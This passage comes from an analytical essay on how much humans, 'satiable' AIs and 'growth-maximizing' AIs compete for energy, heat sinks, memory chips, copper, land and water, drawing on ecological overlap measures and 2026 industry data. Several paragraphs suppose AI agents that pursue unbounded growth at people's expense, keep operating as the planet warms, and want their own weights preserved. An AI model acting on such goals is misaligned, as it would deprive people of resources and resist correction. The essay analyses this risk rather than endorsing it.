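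Pianka and Kirk Winemiller ran into the same difficulty with Australian desert lizards, as Pianka recounts in *Guild Structure and Community Organization*. They shuffled each species' diet among the foods it ate and compared the shuffled diets with the real ones. When they sorted prey into 19 categories, the real diets seemed only slightly more separate than the shuffled ones. When they sorted the same stomach contents into around 200 categories, the species' diets were clearly separate.

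Low overlap may even result from competition. The satiable AI in our example may run on old chips because the growth-maximizing AI outbid it for new ones. The EcoSim manual notes that ecologists have traditionally taken unusually low overlap as a sign of competition, and that high overlap can mean either that there is enough for everyone or that strong competition hasn't yet led the species to use different resources. An assessor should therefore look at what each agent used before the other arrived, and what it would use if the other left.

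The index also compares only two agents at a time. Many weak competitors can together do as much harm as one strong one, an effect ecologists call diffuse competition. *Niche Overlap and Diffuse Competition* (Pianka, 1974) found that niche overlap between desert lizards was lower where more lizard species lived together. An overlap of 0.19 may be harmless with one AI company but harmful with each of fifty.

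Finally, an agent can use up a resource without benefiting from it. A data centre that releases hot water into a river may ruin the fishing, even though it spends nothing on fish. *When do correlations reflect biological similarity in ecological dynamics?* (2026) describes how ecologists lose this distinction when they simplify their models. A detailed model tracks each resource and represents separately how much a species depletes it and how much the species gains from it. The simpler Lotka–Volterra equations replace the resources with a direct effect of each species on the others, which keeps the overlap in resource use but doesn't separate depletion from benefit.

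### The MacArthur–Levins coefficient

Pianka's index gives one number for a pair of agents, so it can't show that one of them suffers more. An older measure, which Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins proposed in 1967, gives a number for each side. For the agent with shares p, it is

M = Σ p_i q_i / Σ p_i²

MacArthur and Levins designed their overlap coefficient to imitate the competition coefficients in the Lotka–Volterra equations, which measure how much one more competitor holds back a population compared with one more of its own members. Among the finches, the overlap coefficient is 0.22 for the pytilia and 0.36 for the weaver. Pianka's index is the geometric mean of these two values (the square root of their product).

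With shares, this doesn't fix the problem of the small town and the giant AI. The human's coefficient is 0.09 / 0.5328, or 0.17, and the growth-maximizing AI's is 0.09 / 0.435, or 0.21. Taken at face value, these mean that the human affects the AI slightly more than the AI affects the human. The coefficients differ only because the human's spending is more concentrated, with 70% going to one thing.

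Krebs explains the coefficient with a specialist that eats some of the foods a generalist eats, so the overlap is total for the specialist but only partial for the generalist. This is sensible, but his formula uses each food's share of the diet and can give the opposite result. If the specialist eats one food and the generalist eats that food and another in equal parts, the specialist's coefficient is 0.5 and the generalist's is 1. The formula fits the explanation if we use amounts instead of shares. If the specialist eats 100 seeds of one kind and the generalist eats 100 of that kind and 100 of another, the specialist's coefficient is 1 and the generalist's is 0.5.

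Using amounts also gives a much more believable answer for our agents. If the growth-maximizing AI spends 100 times as much as the human, the human's coefficient is 16.9 and the AI's is 0.002. The AI crowds the human's pools about as much as 17 more humans would, while the human makes almost no difference to the AI. For a satiable AI with the human's budget, the growth-maximizing AI adds as much crowding as 97 more satiable AIs would. Pianka's index is still 0.19 for the human and 0.996 for the satiable AI, because the difference in budget cancels when we multiply the two coefficients.

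Overlap still doesn't measure harm. Krebs reports that most ecologists now reject overlap measures as competition coefficients, partly because overlap doesn't show that anything is scarce. It makes more sense to compare amounts one pool at a time, and only for pools that are scarce or likely to become scarce.

### Ecological models of AI

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026, *npj Complexity*) proposes assessing the risk from AI with indicators from theoretical ecology, and derives three from models of populations and ecosystems. Its abstract doesn't describe any of the three as a measure of shared resource use. Risk and shared use need different indicators, because a fast-growing population can be a risk whatever it consumes. An indicator of shared use would have to change if an AI switched from farmland to desert while its numbers and growth rate stayed the same.

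*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. AI activity that serves humans helps the human population grow, and activity that serves only the AI's own replication harms it. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. Lo and Zhao assume the harm rather than derive it from any particular input, so we can't use their model to determine whether the AI took people's land, their electricity or something else.

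Human capacity to repair AI systems is one pool that does appear in their model, and it is easy to leave off a needs list. AI systems that share weights and infrastructure can fail together, and they may then depend on humans to restore them. This capacity is limited, so each system can expect less of it as AI systems multiply. A satiable AI that can't restart itself would have to compete with growth-maximizing ones for the same repairs, even if it used almost no electricity.

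## Energy

Energy has the widest gap of any input between the amount that exists and the amount used, so it offers the best chance for growth-maximizing and satiable agents to use separate supplies. But an AI can't run on sunlight that falls in the middle of the Pacific unless someone installs a solar panel there, with either a cable to carry the power away or a server to use it on site.

### The energy budget

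At Earth's distance from the Sun, a square metre facing the light receives about 1,360 watts. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so its total output is that figure times the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit, 150 million kilometres. That area is 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, so the output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts a disc of this light 6,371 kilometres in radius, which carries 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

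Humans use far less than that. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the world's energy consumption in 2022 at 180,000 terawatt-hours, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts.

| Level | Average power in watts | Doublings from the row above |
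|---|---|---|
| Data-centre electricity, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 8.5 |
| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 31 |

The number of doublings between two rows is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Humans use about 370 times as much energy as data centres, which is between eight and nine doublings, since 2⁸ is 256 and 2⁹ is 512.

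World electricity use was 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), so data centres used 1.7% of it. In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its November outlook projects 1,000 terawatt-hours, an average of 114 gigawatts, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the growth in data centre use, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That would be roughly double their 2025 use. The IEA's April 2025 base case projected about 1,200 terawatt-hours for 2035, according to Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan's electricity usage by 2030* (2025), but the agency has since said that growth after 2030 could be stronger.

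A satiable agent may need less electricity over time even as AI's total use grows. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. People are running more tasks and heavier ones, such as video generation, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If the tenfold improvement continued, an AI that was satisfied with running the same thousand tasks every year would need a tenth as much electricity each year as the year before. A growth-maximizing agent would use the saved electricity to run more tasks. An AI that wants its own weights to keep running would benefit less, because it gains only from improvements that don't change its weights, such as better chips.

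### Why a count of doublings is not a forecast

Human energy use would have to double 13 times to match the sunlight that Earth intercepts, and how long that would take depends on the growth rate. Balbi and Lingam note that human energy use has grown by about 2% a year on average in the industrial era. At that rate it doubles every 35 years, and 13 doublings would take about 450 years. Data-centre electricity use grew 17% in 2025. At that rate, a doubling would take 4.4 years and all 13 would take 57 years. Carl Shulman, in the interview discussed below, thinks an automated industry could eventually double its energy supply every month, a pace at which the 13 doublings would take 13 months.

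These growth rates may not last. Each doubling requires as much new capacity as already exists. The IEA's November projection implies growth of about 16% a year for data centres, slightly below the 2025 rate, and the agency says that shortages of chips and power equipment limit the growth it projects. Balbi and Lingam assume steady growth in their calculations but warn that this assumption may not hold.

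The count of doublings still helps show how late a shortage would become visible. Three doublings before an agent takes all of Earth's sunlight, it is using only an eighth of it, and the rest would still appear unused. If the agent's use doubled every month, people would then have three months left to respond.

### Energy that someone can deliver

Sunlight is plentiful, but data centres mostly need firm power (electricity available at any hour) at a particular site, which is much scarcer. More than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large consumers are waiting for grid connections, according to IEA figures in Infobae. In parts of Britain and North America, getting power to a new AI data centre can take five to 15 years, as Space Daily's *In parts of Britain and North America, securing the power* (2026) reports.

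Transmission lines often limit how soon data centres can get power. Developers can finish a renewable power plant in one to five years, but transmission work can take three to five times longer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects the world to add 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity over the next decade, up from 5,000 in the last one, but much of it may not be where data centres need it. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids could support at their peak, although the IEA doesn't expect them to build everything.

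In a place like Northern Virginia, a household, a satiable AI and a growth-maximizing AI all draw on the same limited electricity supply. Prices and rationing rules determine who gets less than they need. The satiable AI has some flexibility if it doesn't mind interruptions. The IEA suggests that grid operators could connect customers sooner if those customers accept non-firm power, which the operator may cut off when the grid is short. A hospital could hardly accept those terms, and neither could an AI that wants to run without interruption.

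Even data centres that leave the grid compete with city power stations for gas turbines. Some American developers are building gas-fired generators next to their data centres. The IEA calculates that a reliable private supply needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, because there is no grid to draw on when a generator fails or the load jumps. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists turbines among the bottlenecks, along with transformers and transmission lines.

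### Shulman's machine economy

All these shortages come from the time it takes people to build things. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman asks what would limit growth once AI systems and robots could do the building.

Factories today need workers, so the number of people limits how fast industry can expand. If robots could make more robots, solar panels and chips, that limit would disappear. The best solar panels already generate the energy used to make them in less than a year, or about eight months in a sunny desert. Shulman thinks further progress could cut the doubling time for energy to about a month. Growth would then continue until it was limited by something machines can't make more of, such as sunlight or the planet's capacity to shed heat.

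He estimates that harvesting 5 or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth would provide a million watts for every person alive, enough to run 50,000 computers per person if each used 20 watts, as a human brain does. This is about 400 times the present world average, so supplying everyone at today's average would take about a quarter of 1% of it. Most sunlight falls on oceans and other places where hardly anyone lives, so in principle the machines could collect it without reducing anyone's current supply.

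The host, Rob Wiblin, objects that the world struggles to build a dozen nuclear reactors a year. Shulman answers that one country that allowed rapid construction would become so rich and powerful that others would feel pressure to follow. He thinks a transition of roughly this kind is more likely than not to begin within 20 years. His point about permissive countries seems right as far as permits are concerned, but it doesn't show that monthly doublings are achievable. A machine economy still has to make every part it needs, so its growth is limited by whichever part takes longest to produce.

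Nuclear fission could supply enormous amounts of energy without solar panels, but Shulman says that heat would then be the limit. He remarks that enough reactors on Earth would eventually boil the oceans.

### The shared heat sink

Nearly all the energy used on Earth ends up as heat, whether it started as gas, uranium or power beamed down from orbit. Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it to space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. An agent that brings its own fuel and generators can stay off the grid, but it releases its heat into the same air and oceans as everyone else.

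Balbi and Lingam calculate the warming by balancing the energy that arrives at each square metre of Earth's surface against the energy that leaves:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the incoming sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction that Earth reflects, about 0.3. S is divided by 4 because a sphere has four times the surface area of the disc that catches the light. Q is the waste heat from human or machine activity. T is the surface temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), σ is a physical constant, and τ describes how easily heat escapes through the atmosphere.

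Without waste heat, the left side is 1,360 × 0.7 / 4, or 238 watts per square metre. One percent of that is 2.38 watts per square metre, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts over Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, which is about 60 times present human energy use. Outgoing heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so Earth sheds 1% more heat when that temperature rises by about 0.25%.

The warming from a quarter of 1% rise in temperature depends on which temperature is used. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvins (−18 °C), which gives a warming of 0.64 °C. Balbi and Lingam's formula applies the same percentage to the average surface temperature of 288 kelvins and gives 0.72 °C. The surface figure is larger because the formula keeps τ constant, so the heat radiated by the surface has to rise in proportion to the heat leaving Earth.

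Both results leave out feedbacks, such as the extra heat trapped by the additional water vapour in warmer air. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations of waste heat in the continental United States and western Europe. For 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. If the same ratio applied worldwide, which is only a guess, the 1% case would cause about 0.9 to 1.1 °C of warming.

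Waste heat is a minor problem for now, averaging 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere. But energy use would reach the 1% level after only about six more doublings, and would match Earth's whole supply of sunlight after 13, so the heat sink would become scarce long before sunlight did. Balbi and Lingam also cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of 6 °C might cause a global collapse in biodiversity. By their formula, that much warming would take about 500 times present energy use, or nine doublings.

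Solar power on the ground partly avoids the heat problem because the sunlight would have arrived anyway. A panel adds heat only if it reflects less light than the surface it covers. Under Balbi and Lingam's ideal assumptions, with perfectly black panels that convert all the light they catch, the added heat is 30% of the power supplied. Real panels convert much less. At an illustrative 25% efficiency, a black panel on ground that reflects 30% of sunlight adds 1.2 watts of heat for every watt of electricity. The same panel would add very little heat on open ocean, which is already dark. A nuclear power station releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity, including the heat produced when the electricity is used.

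Shulman's figure of a million watts per person therefore looks generous, since it comes to 8 × 10¹⁵ watts for eight billion people. If all of that were new heat, as with fission, Earth would warm by about 4.6 °C before feedbacks. With ideal solar panels, the warming would be 1.4 °C.

People or machines could also offset some of the waste heat. Reflecting 30.7% of sunlight instead of 30% would cancel the 1% increase. Removing all the greenhouse gases that people have added would offset waste heat equal to about 67 times present energy use. Each measure would be a huge undertaking. If the world would otherwise accept at most 60 times present energy use, each would let a growth-maximizing agent double its energy use about once more.

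Who would suffer from the warming depends on how much heat they can tolerate. Crops and human bodies can tolerate only a narrow range of temperatures. A satiable AI would mostly face higher cooling costs. The growth-maximizing machines that caused the warming might be able to keep working through several degrees of it, so they would have little reason of their own to stop. Using very little energy would not protect anyone, because even those who emit almost no heat would live in the warmer climate.

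Waste heat is released only while energy is being used, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a limit on energy use could work quickly. Shulman suggests heat-emission quotas that countries might share out by population or past economic contribution. If governments capped waste heat at the 1% level, present human energy use would take up less than 2% of the allowance. That would leave plenty of room for people and satiable AIs, if someone could enforce the cap on growth-maximizing AIs.

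### Computing in orbit

Shulman's other answer is to move computing off the planet. Chips don't have to be near the people who use their results, and by his estimate the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth does.

Companies have only just started to test AI data centers in space. WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying four of its AI chips. The satellite's orbit keeps its solar panels in almost constant sunlight. The chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time because their heat is hard to remove. On Earth, air or water carries heat away from a chip, but in a vacuum a satellite has to radiate it. A radiator at 60 °C sheds roughly 1,250 watts per square metre if both sides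 face dark sky. A 10-kilowatt server would need about eight square metres of radiator, and a gigawatt of servers would need about 0.8 square kilometres, all of which would have to be launched into orbit.

Google researchers calculated in June 2026 that power in orbit costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year, compared with $570 to $3,000 for an American data centre, according to TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*. If launch costs fell to $200 a kilogram, which the researchers consider plausible by the mid-2030s, power in orbit would cost around $810 per kilowatt per year. Companies may build in orbit before then. Patrick Bowen, who runs a chip company, told TechTarget that SpaceX only has to be faster than builders on the ground, not cheaper. SpaceX expects to start deploying computing satellites as early as 2028.

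A server in orbit needs no grid connection or gas turbine, and nearly all its heat goes into space, so it uses a separate energy supply and heat sink from data centres on the ground. This separation holds only if the energy is used in orbit. Balbi and Lingam point out that mirrors or panels in space would warm Earth further if they sent additional energy down to the surface. A satellite that sends down only answers to questions adds almost no heat. The server still needs chips from the same factories that supply data centres on the ground.

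Cheap power in orbit wouldn't necessarily reduce demand on the ground, because a growth-maximizing agent would use both as long as each was worth the cost.

### How far the pools overlap

Satiable and growth-maximizing AIs currently draw on almost exactly the same energy supply, since they run in the same kinds of buildings on the same grids. Humans compete with both for electricity where a grid is at capacity, but hardly at all where it has power to spare. The energy in people's food comes mostly from sunlight on farmland, and data centres have taken very little of that land. Humans and AIs also release waste heat into the same environment, but data centres add only about a ten-thousandth of a watt per square metre of the Earth's surface, so this isn't yet a reason for conflict.

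Large growth confined to Earth would make the overlap much worse. More power lines could relieve crowding on the grids, and solar panels at sea could spare farmland, but the heat from energy use would affect everyone. At 60 times present energy use, the warming would be serious, and at 500 times it could be disastrous for humans. Switching energy sources wouldn't help much, except for a switch to ground-based solar power, which still adds some heat.

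If the growth took place in space instead, the two kinds of agent would use almost entirely separate energy supplies for a great many doublings, until collectors around the Sun began to block Earth's light. If an agent spread collectors evenly around the Sun, inside Earth's orbit, and caught 1% of its light, it would have over 20 million times as much power as Earth intercepts, and Earth would lose 1% of its sunlight. The collectors would give the energy off again as infrared, some of which would keep Earth warm, but crops can't grow on infrared. The agent could leave a gap for Earth by giving up one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, but it might not choose to.

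## Compute, materials, land and water

A satiable AI and a growth-maximizing one both need processors, memory and servers to run, though their goals may be very different. People's phones and computers contain memory from the same factories that supply data centres. The companies building AI data centres are a rough stand-in for growth-maximizing agents, because they have been buying nearly all the memory they can get.

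### From wafer to rack

An AI server begins as thin discs of silicon called wafers. One kind of factory turns them into processors and another turns them into memory chips. DRAM holds whatever a processor is working on, and NAND keeps files when the power is off. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. A packaging plant joins the stack to the processor. A server maker then combines several of these packages with ordinary DRAM and NAND, and a data-centre operator mounts the servers in racks and connects them to power.

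In 2026 memory was in short supply at several of these stages. SK hynix, a South Korean company and one of three that make most of the world's memory, told analysts that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Some customers were choosing HBM stacks of eight chips instead of twelve so that they could spread the same memory across more AI processors. They would have had little reason to do that unless they had more processors than they could equip with full stacks, so memory was probably the tighter limit.

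Ordinary DRAM was also in short supply. Sanjay Mehrotra, who runs the memory maker Micron, said in June's *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that customers were putting less memory in each server than he had expected so that they could ship more servers. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* describes how an Arizona maker of military communications equipment lost servers it had ordered months ahead. The company heard in late May that they were on their way, but days later the supplier gave them to a "more important order". It bought replacements from three smaller manufacturers for an extra $2,000.

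### How memory production moved to AI

HBM takes up far more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the ratio at three to one, so wafers that could have become three gigabytes of DDR5, the standard memory in new servers and PCs, yield only one gigabyte of HBM. S&P Global (2026) reports that the ratio is now above three and rises with each generation. At three to one, a company that moves 10% of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM loses 10% of its output and gains back 3.3%, so it makes 6.7% less memory in total from the same number of wafers. Mehrotra added that manufacturers had also switched some cleanrooms (the dust-free halls where they make chips) from NAND to DRAM, which made storage scarcer too.

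In 2026, AI also began to compete more directly for the kind of memory used in PCs. AI agents that carry out long tasks rely heavily on servers with conventional processors and DDR5 memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026) reports that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter, even though HBM revenue nearly doubled, because revenue from ordinary memory grew faster. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "quite terrible" that personal computers held so much of the world's limited DRAM, and later said people had taken the remark out of context. The market research firm IDC estimated that long-term agreements and AI orders took up about half of all memory capacity by December, according to Windows Central's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026).

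### What happened to prices, phones and PCs

The contract price of one common DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar. DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, and nearly all of the increase came from higher prices.

The supply of memory barely responded to higher prices. In December 2025, Micron expected the industry to ship around 20% more DRAM in 2026 than in 2025. By June it expected growth in the low to mid-20s, which would put 2026 supply at most about 4% above the first forecast. Micron's DRAM prices had risen by more than 60% in a single quarter. That implies a supply elasticity of less than 0.1 over the half-year, so a 10% price rise brought less than 1% more memory.

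Phone makers had to raise prices or sell phones with less memory, and many people stopped buying. Shipments fell 22% in the third quarter, to 255.3 million, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) had forecast a 16.7% fall for the whole year in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. IDC's December forecast is slightly better for 2026, with a 14% fall, but it predicts a further 12.6% fall in 2027, Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The table shows the December forecast in millions of devices. The 2025 totals for all smartphones and PCs are calculated backwards from IDC's percentages, and the figures for phones under 200 dollars come from DonanımHaber's *Bellek krizi* (2026).

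| Device | 2025 | 2027 (forecast) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smartphones | 1,268 | 953 | −25% |
| Smartphones under 200 dollars | 533 | 180 | −66% |
| All other smartphones | 735 | 773 | +5% |
| PCs | 296 | 227 | −23% |

On these numbers, the whole fall in phone shipments comes from cheap phones. Some of those models will stay on sale at more than 200 dollars and move to the third row, but someone with only 200 dollars to spend won't be able to buy them.

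Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up more of their cost. An analyst quoted by TechRadar said DRAM used to cost 20 to 30 cents a gigabit and now costs about 2 dollars. At those average prices, the memory in an 8-gigabyte phone, which is 64 gigabits, has gone from about 16 dollars to 128. IT-Online's *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices* (2026) notes that an increase that is manageable on a $1,200 phone can wipe out the profit on a $200 one. Even expensive phones are affected. Google cut the basic memory of its Pixel 11 Pro models from 16 gigabytes to 12 and raised their prices. Marketplace's *AI infrastructure is making smartphones pricier* (2026) reports that phone prices had risen by 15% on average, and by more in markets where people can least afford it.

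The same price rise would affect a satiable AI less. The trillion-weight model from the needs list fills one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. That much memory would have cost about $2,000 at the old price and would cost $16,000 now, or $32,000 at the $4 a gigabit that the newest HBM is approaching. Even $32,000 is only 8% of the price of the $400,000 server in that example. An AI that wants only to be stored would pay about $180 a year more if its three hard drives doubled in price. But if no memory is available at any price, an AI whose server has failed can't run, while a phone owner can keep an old phone for another year.

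### When the shortage might end

Producers expect the memory shortage to last for years. SK hynix (2026) says demand will exceed supply through 2030. Its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). A year earlier, the company had expected HBM to stay short only through 2027, as Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix* (2025) reported. Samsung expects a tight market through 2028. Mehrotra expects gradual improvement in 2028 but can't see when supply will catch up.

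New factories are slow to build, and Mehrotra says construction is short of skilled workers, permits and energy infrastructure. Micron's first new factory in Idaho should produce wafers in mid-2027 and its second in late 2028. The company raised its construction budget in September, but most of the extra money won't provide cleanrooms until late 2028 or later, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, or about 22% a year. Micron expected shipments to grow roughly that fast in 2026, when the shortage got worse, so the added capacity may not be enough unless demand slows.

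There is reason to doubt the producers' dates, since producers profit when customers fear a long shortage. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School notes that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived, and he expects that supply in late 2027 or 2028. IDC doesn't expect prices to stabilize before the second half of 2028.

Long contracts may delay relief for buyers without them. SK hynix has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under agreements that typically last five years, and Micron has promised customers over 75% of its 2027 output, according to 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会*. Buyers may have to pay 25 to 30% in advance. A satiable agent's needs are easy to predict, which suits a long contract, and small buyers can sometimes get one. Nine of Micron's first 16 agreements were with smaller customers in the car industry.

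### Whether old chips are a separate pool

An agent with modest needs might be able to live on chips that growth-maximizing agents no longer want. Old chips are cheap to buy but use more electricity for the same work. The table gives peak figures from the specifications of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors. Arithmetic is in trillions of 16-bit operations per second, and memory speed is in gigabytes per second.

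| Chip and launch year | Power in watts | Arithmetic per watt | Memory speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2017 | 300 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| A100, 2020 | 400 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| H100, 2022 | 700 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| B200, 2024 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 |

A server that handles many conversations at once depends heavily on arithmetic, and the B200 does nearly three times as much arithmetic per watt as the A100. But when a model writes a single answer, its speed depends mostly on how fast the memory can deliver the weights. The B200's advantage in memory speed per watt is much smaller, and the H100 is slightly worse than the A100 on this measure. The trillion-weight model needs at least 13 A100s or six B200s. The A100s would draw a little less power in total and write a single answer at about half the speed, which might suit an AI that doesn't need to think quickly and doesn't share its server.

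For heavier work, the grid connection matters more than the electricity bill. Suppose, for illustration, that a new B200 costs $40,000 and lasts five years, which is 91 cents an hour, and that electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The B200 draws one kilowatt, so it costs $1.01 an hour to own and run. About seven A100s do the same arithmetic and draw 2.9 kilowatts, so if they were free, they would cost only 29 cents an hour to run. The old chips save 72 cents an hour but take up an extra 1.9 kilowatts of the site's grid connection. If another user would pay more than 38 cents an hour for each of those kilowatts, the old chips are the more expensive choice.

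At a busy site, another user would probably outbid someone running old chips. On-demand rental prices varied a lot in 2025, but a B200 typically rented for about $5 an hour and an A100 for about $1.50. After paying for the chip and its electricity, the B200's owner had about $4 an hour left for the building, network, staff and profit, and a tenth of that would be enough to outbid the user of the old chips. At those rental prices, the same arithmetic cost more than twice as much on A100s as on a B200. Old chips would make most sense at a site that nobody else wants.

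Failures shrink the pool of old chips over time. Meta reported 220 interruptions from faults in processors and their memory during a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a server with eight processors would have a fault about every 16 months. Those chips were fairly new, and many faults need only a restart, so this rate is a poor guide to how fast old chips wear out. If 5% of old chips failed permanently each year, half would be gone in less than 14 years. A growth-maximizing agent that keeps upgrading could refill the pool with its discarded chips, but it may keep them if it has enough power to run both old and new ones.

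Memory prices suggest that buyers of older chips compete for the same supply as buyers of newer ones. TechRadar reports that contract prices rose over three months by 24% for DDR4 and by 20% for DDR5, the next generation. A common DDR4 chip reached a record $27.50 in October, or $3.44 a gigabit, compared with $3 a gigabit in September for the DDR5 chip above. Factories have to choose which kind to make in the same limited space, so a shortage of one soon becomes a shortage of both.

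A satiable AI that has to buy or replace hardware therefore faces competition from growth-maximizing ones. Humans face the same competition when they buy devices, especially if they can afford only cheap ones. New memory factories take years to build, so neither satiable AIs nor humans can count on much relief before 2028.

### Copper

On current estimates, building new data centres would take under 2% of the refined copper the world uses each year. The IEA projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, which implies that their average demand will grow by about 12 gigawatts a year. If the new sites run at two-thirds of their capacity, companies have to build about 18 gigawatts a year. At a commonly quoted estimate of 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, they would need roughly 480,000 tonnes a year, while the world uses 28 million tonnes or so.

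The share can be much larger within one country. If 40% of the building took place in the United States, it would need about 190,000 tonnes of refined copper a year, or 11% of what the country uses. But copper is cheap to ship, so the United States can import more, and the world total is a better measure of scarcity.

Higher copper prices would not hurt humans or satiable AIs much. An American house contains about 200 kilograms of copper, and a data centre contains about 270 kilograms for each 10-kilowatt server. If copper cost $10,000 a tonne and the price doubled, this would add $2,000 to the cost of the house and $2,700 to the cost of the $400,000 server. The larger risk is to the power grid, which, like data centres, needs copper for cables and transformers.

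A new copper mine can take more than 15 years to go from discovery to production. Recycling copper and expanding existing mines are quicker, and aluminium can replace copper in many cables. A growth-maximizing agent that doubled its rate of construction every year would soon exhaust those options. After six doublings, it would need more copper than the world uses today.

### Land

Data-centre buildings take up very little of the world's land. If each megawatt of average power use takes half a hectare, today's data centres cover about 27,500 hectares, an area equal to 0.002% of the world's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland. Even if half of that area were in the United States, it would equal only about 0.004% of American farmland.

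A growth-maximizing agent might need most of its land for its power supply. A solar farm produces roughly 100 kilowatts per hectare, averaged over day and night, so powering today's data centres this way would take 550,000 hectares, or 20 times the area of the data centres. That is equal to only 0.03% of the world's cropland, but an agent that used eight times as much energy as humanity does now would need an area equal to all of that cropland. It could build in deserts instead, although farmland is often flatter and closer to existing power lines.

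Even the buildings can cause local conflicts over land. In 2023, Prince William County in Virginia approved data centres on about 850 hectares of mostly rural land, roughly 1% of the county. Some landowners wanted to sell, while other residents fought the plan, partly because the site borders a Civil War battlefield. In 2025 a judge cancelled the approval because the county hadn't given proper notice of the public hearing. Residents had a legal way to object, but a landowner's decision to sell can still change the area for neighbours who never wanted to sell.

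Humans are more exposed than satiable AIs to competition for land. A 10-kilowatt server needs about 50 square metres of data centre and, if it runs on solar power, another 1,000 square metres of panels. One person's food takes about 2,000 square metres of crops at the world average, plus pasture, and that land must have decent soil and enough water. The supply of land hardly grows. Governments can rezone it within a few years, but making up for lost cropland requires higher yields, new fields or a change of diet.

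### Water

Data centres and many of the power stations that supply them evaporate water for cooling. The IEA estimated in 2025 that the two together consumed about 560 billion litres a year worldwide. That is 0.014% of the roughly 4,000 trillion litres that people take from rivers, lakes and wells each year. In the United States, data centres used about 66 billion litres on site in 2023, or 0.015% of the country's withdrawals.

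National totals can obscure heavy local water use. In 2021, Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000 people, used 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) of water. This was about 0.0003% of national withdrawals but more than a quarter of the city's water use. The city treated the figures as a trade secret and took legal action to keep them from a newspaper, then released them in 2022. Google was planning two more data centres there, which worried some residents and farmers. It had agreed to pay 28.5 million dollars for water system improvements that would also increase the city's supply. This is a conflict over a shared, limited supply, though the figures don't show that any household went without water.

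A similar fear didn't come true in Mesa, Arizona. In 2019 the desert city agreed that Google could eventually use up to 4 million gallons of water a day, about four times what its data centres used in The Dalles. But in 2023 Google announced that it would cool the Mesa site with air, which removed most of its need for water. Air cooling takes more electricity, so the change added to the demand for power, especially on the hottest afternoons, when households are also running their air conditioners.

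A satiable AI can make the same switch or use treated wastewater, so it doesn't depend much on a town's drinking water. Humans need that water and risk shortages wherever a growing data centre shares a small supply with them. A developer can avoid most of this risk by choosing another cooling system before construction. If the site already depends on the town's water, adding wells, pipes or reservoirs may take years.

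## Human attention and legal standing

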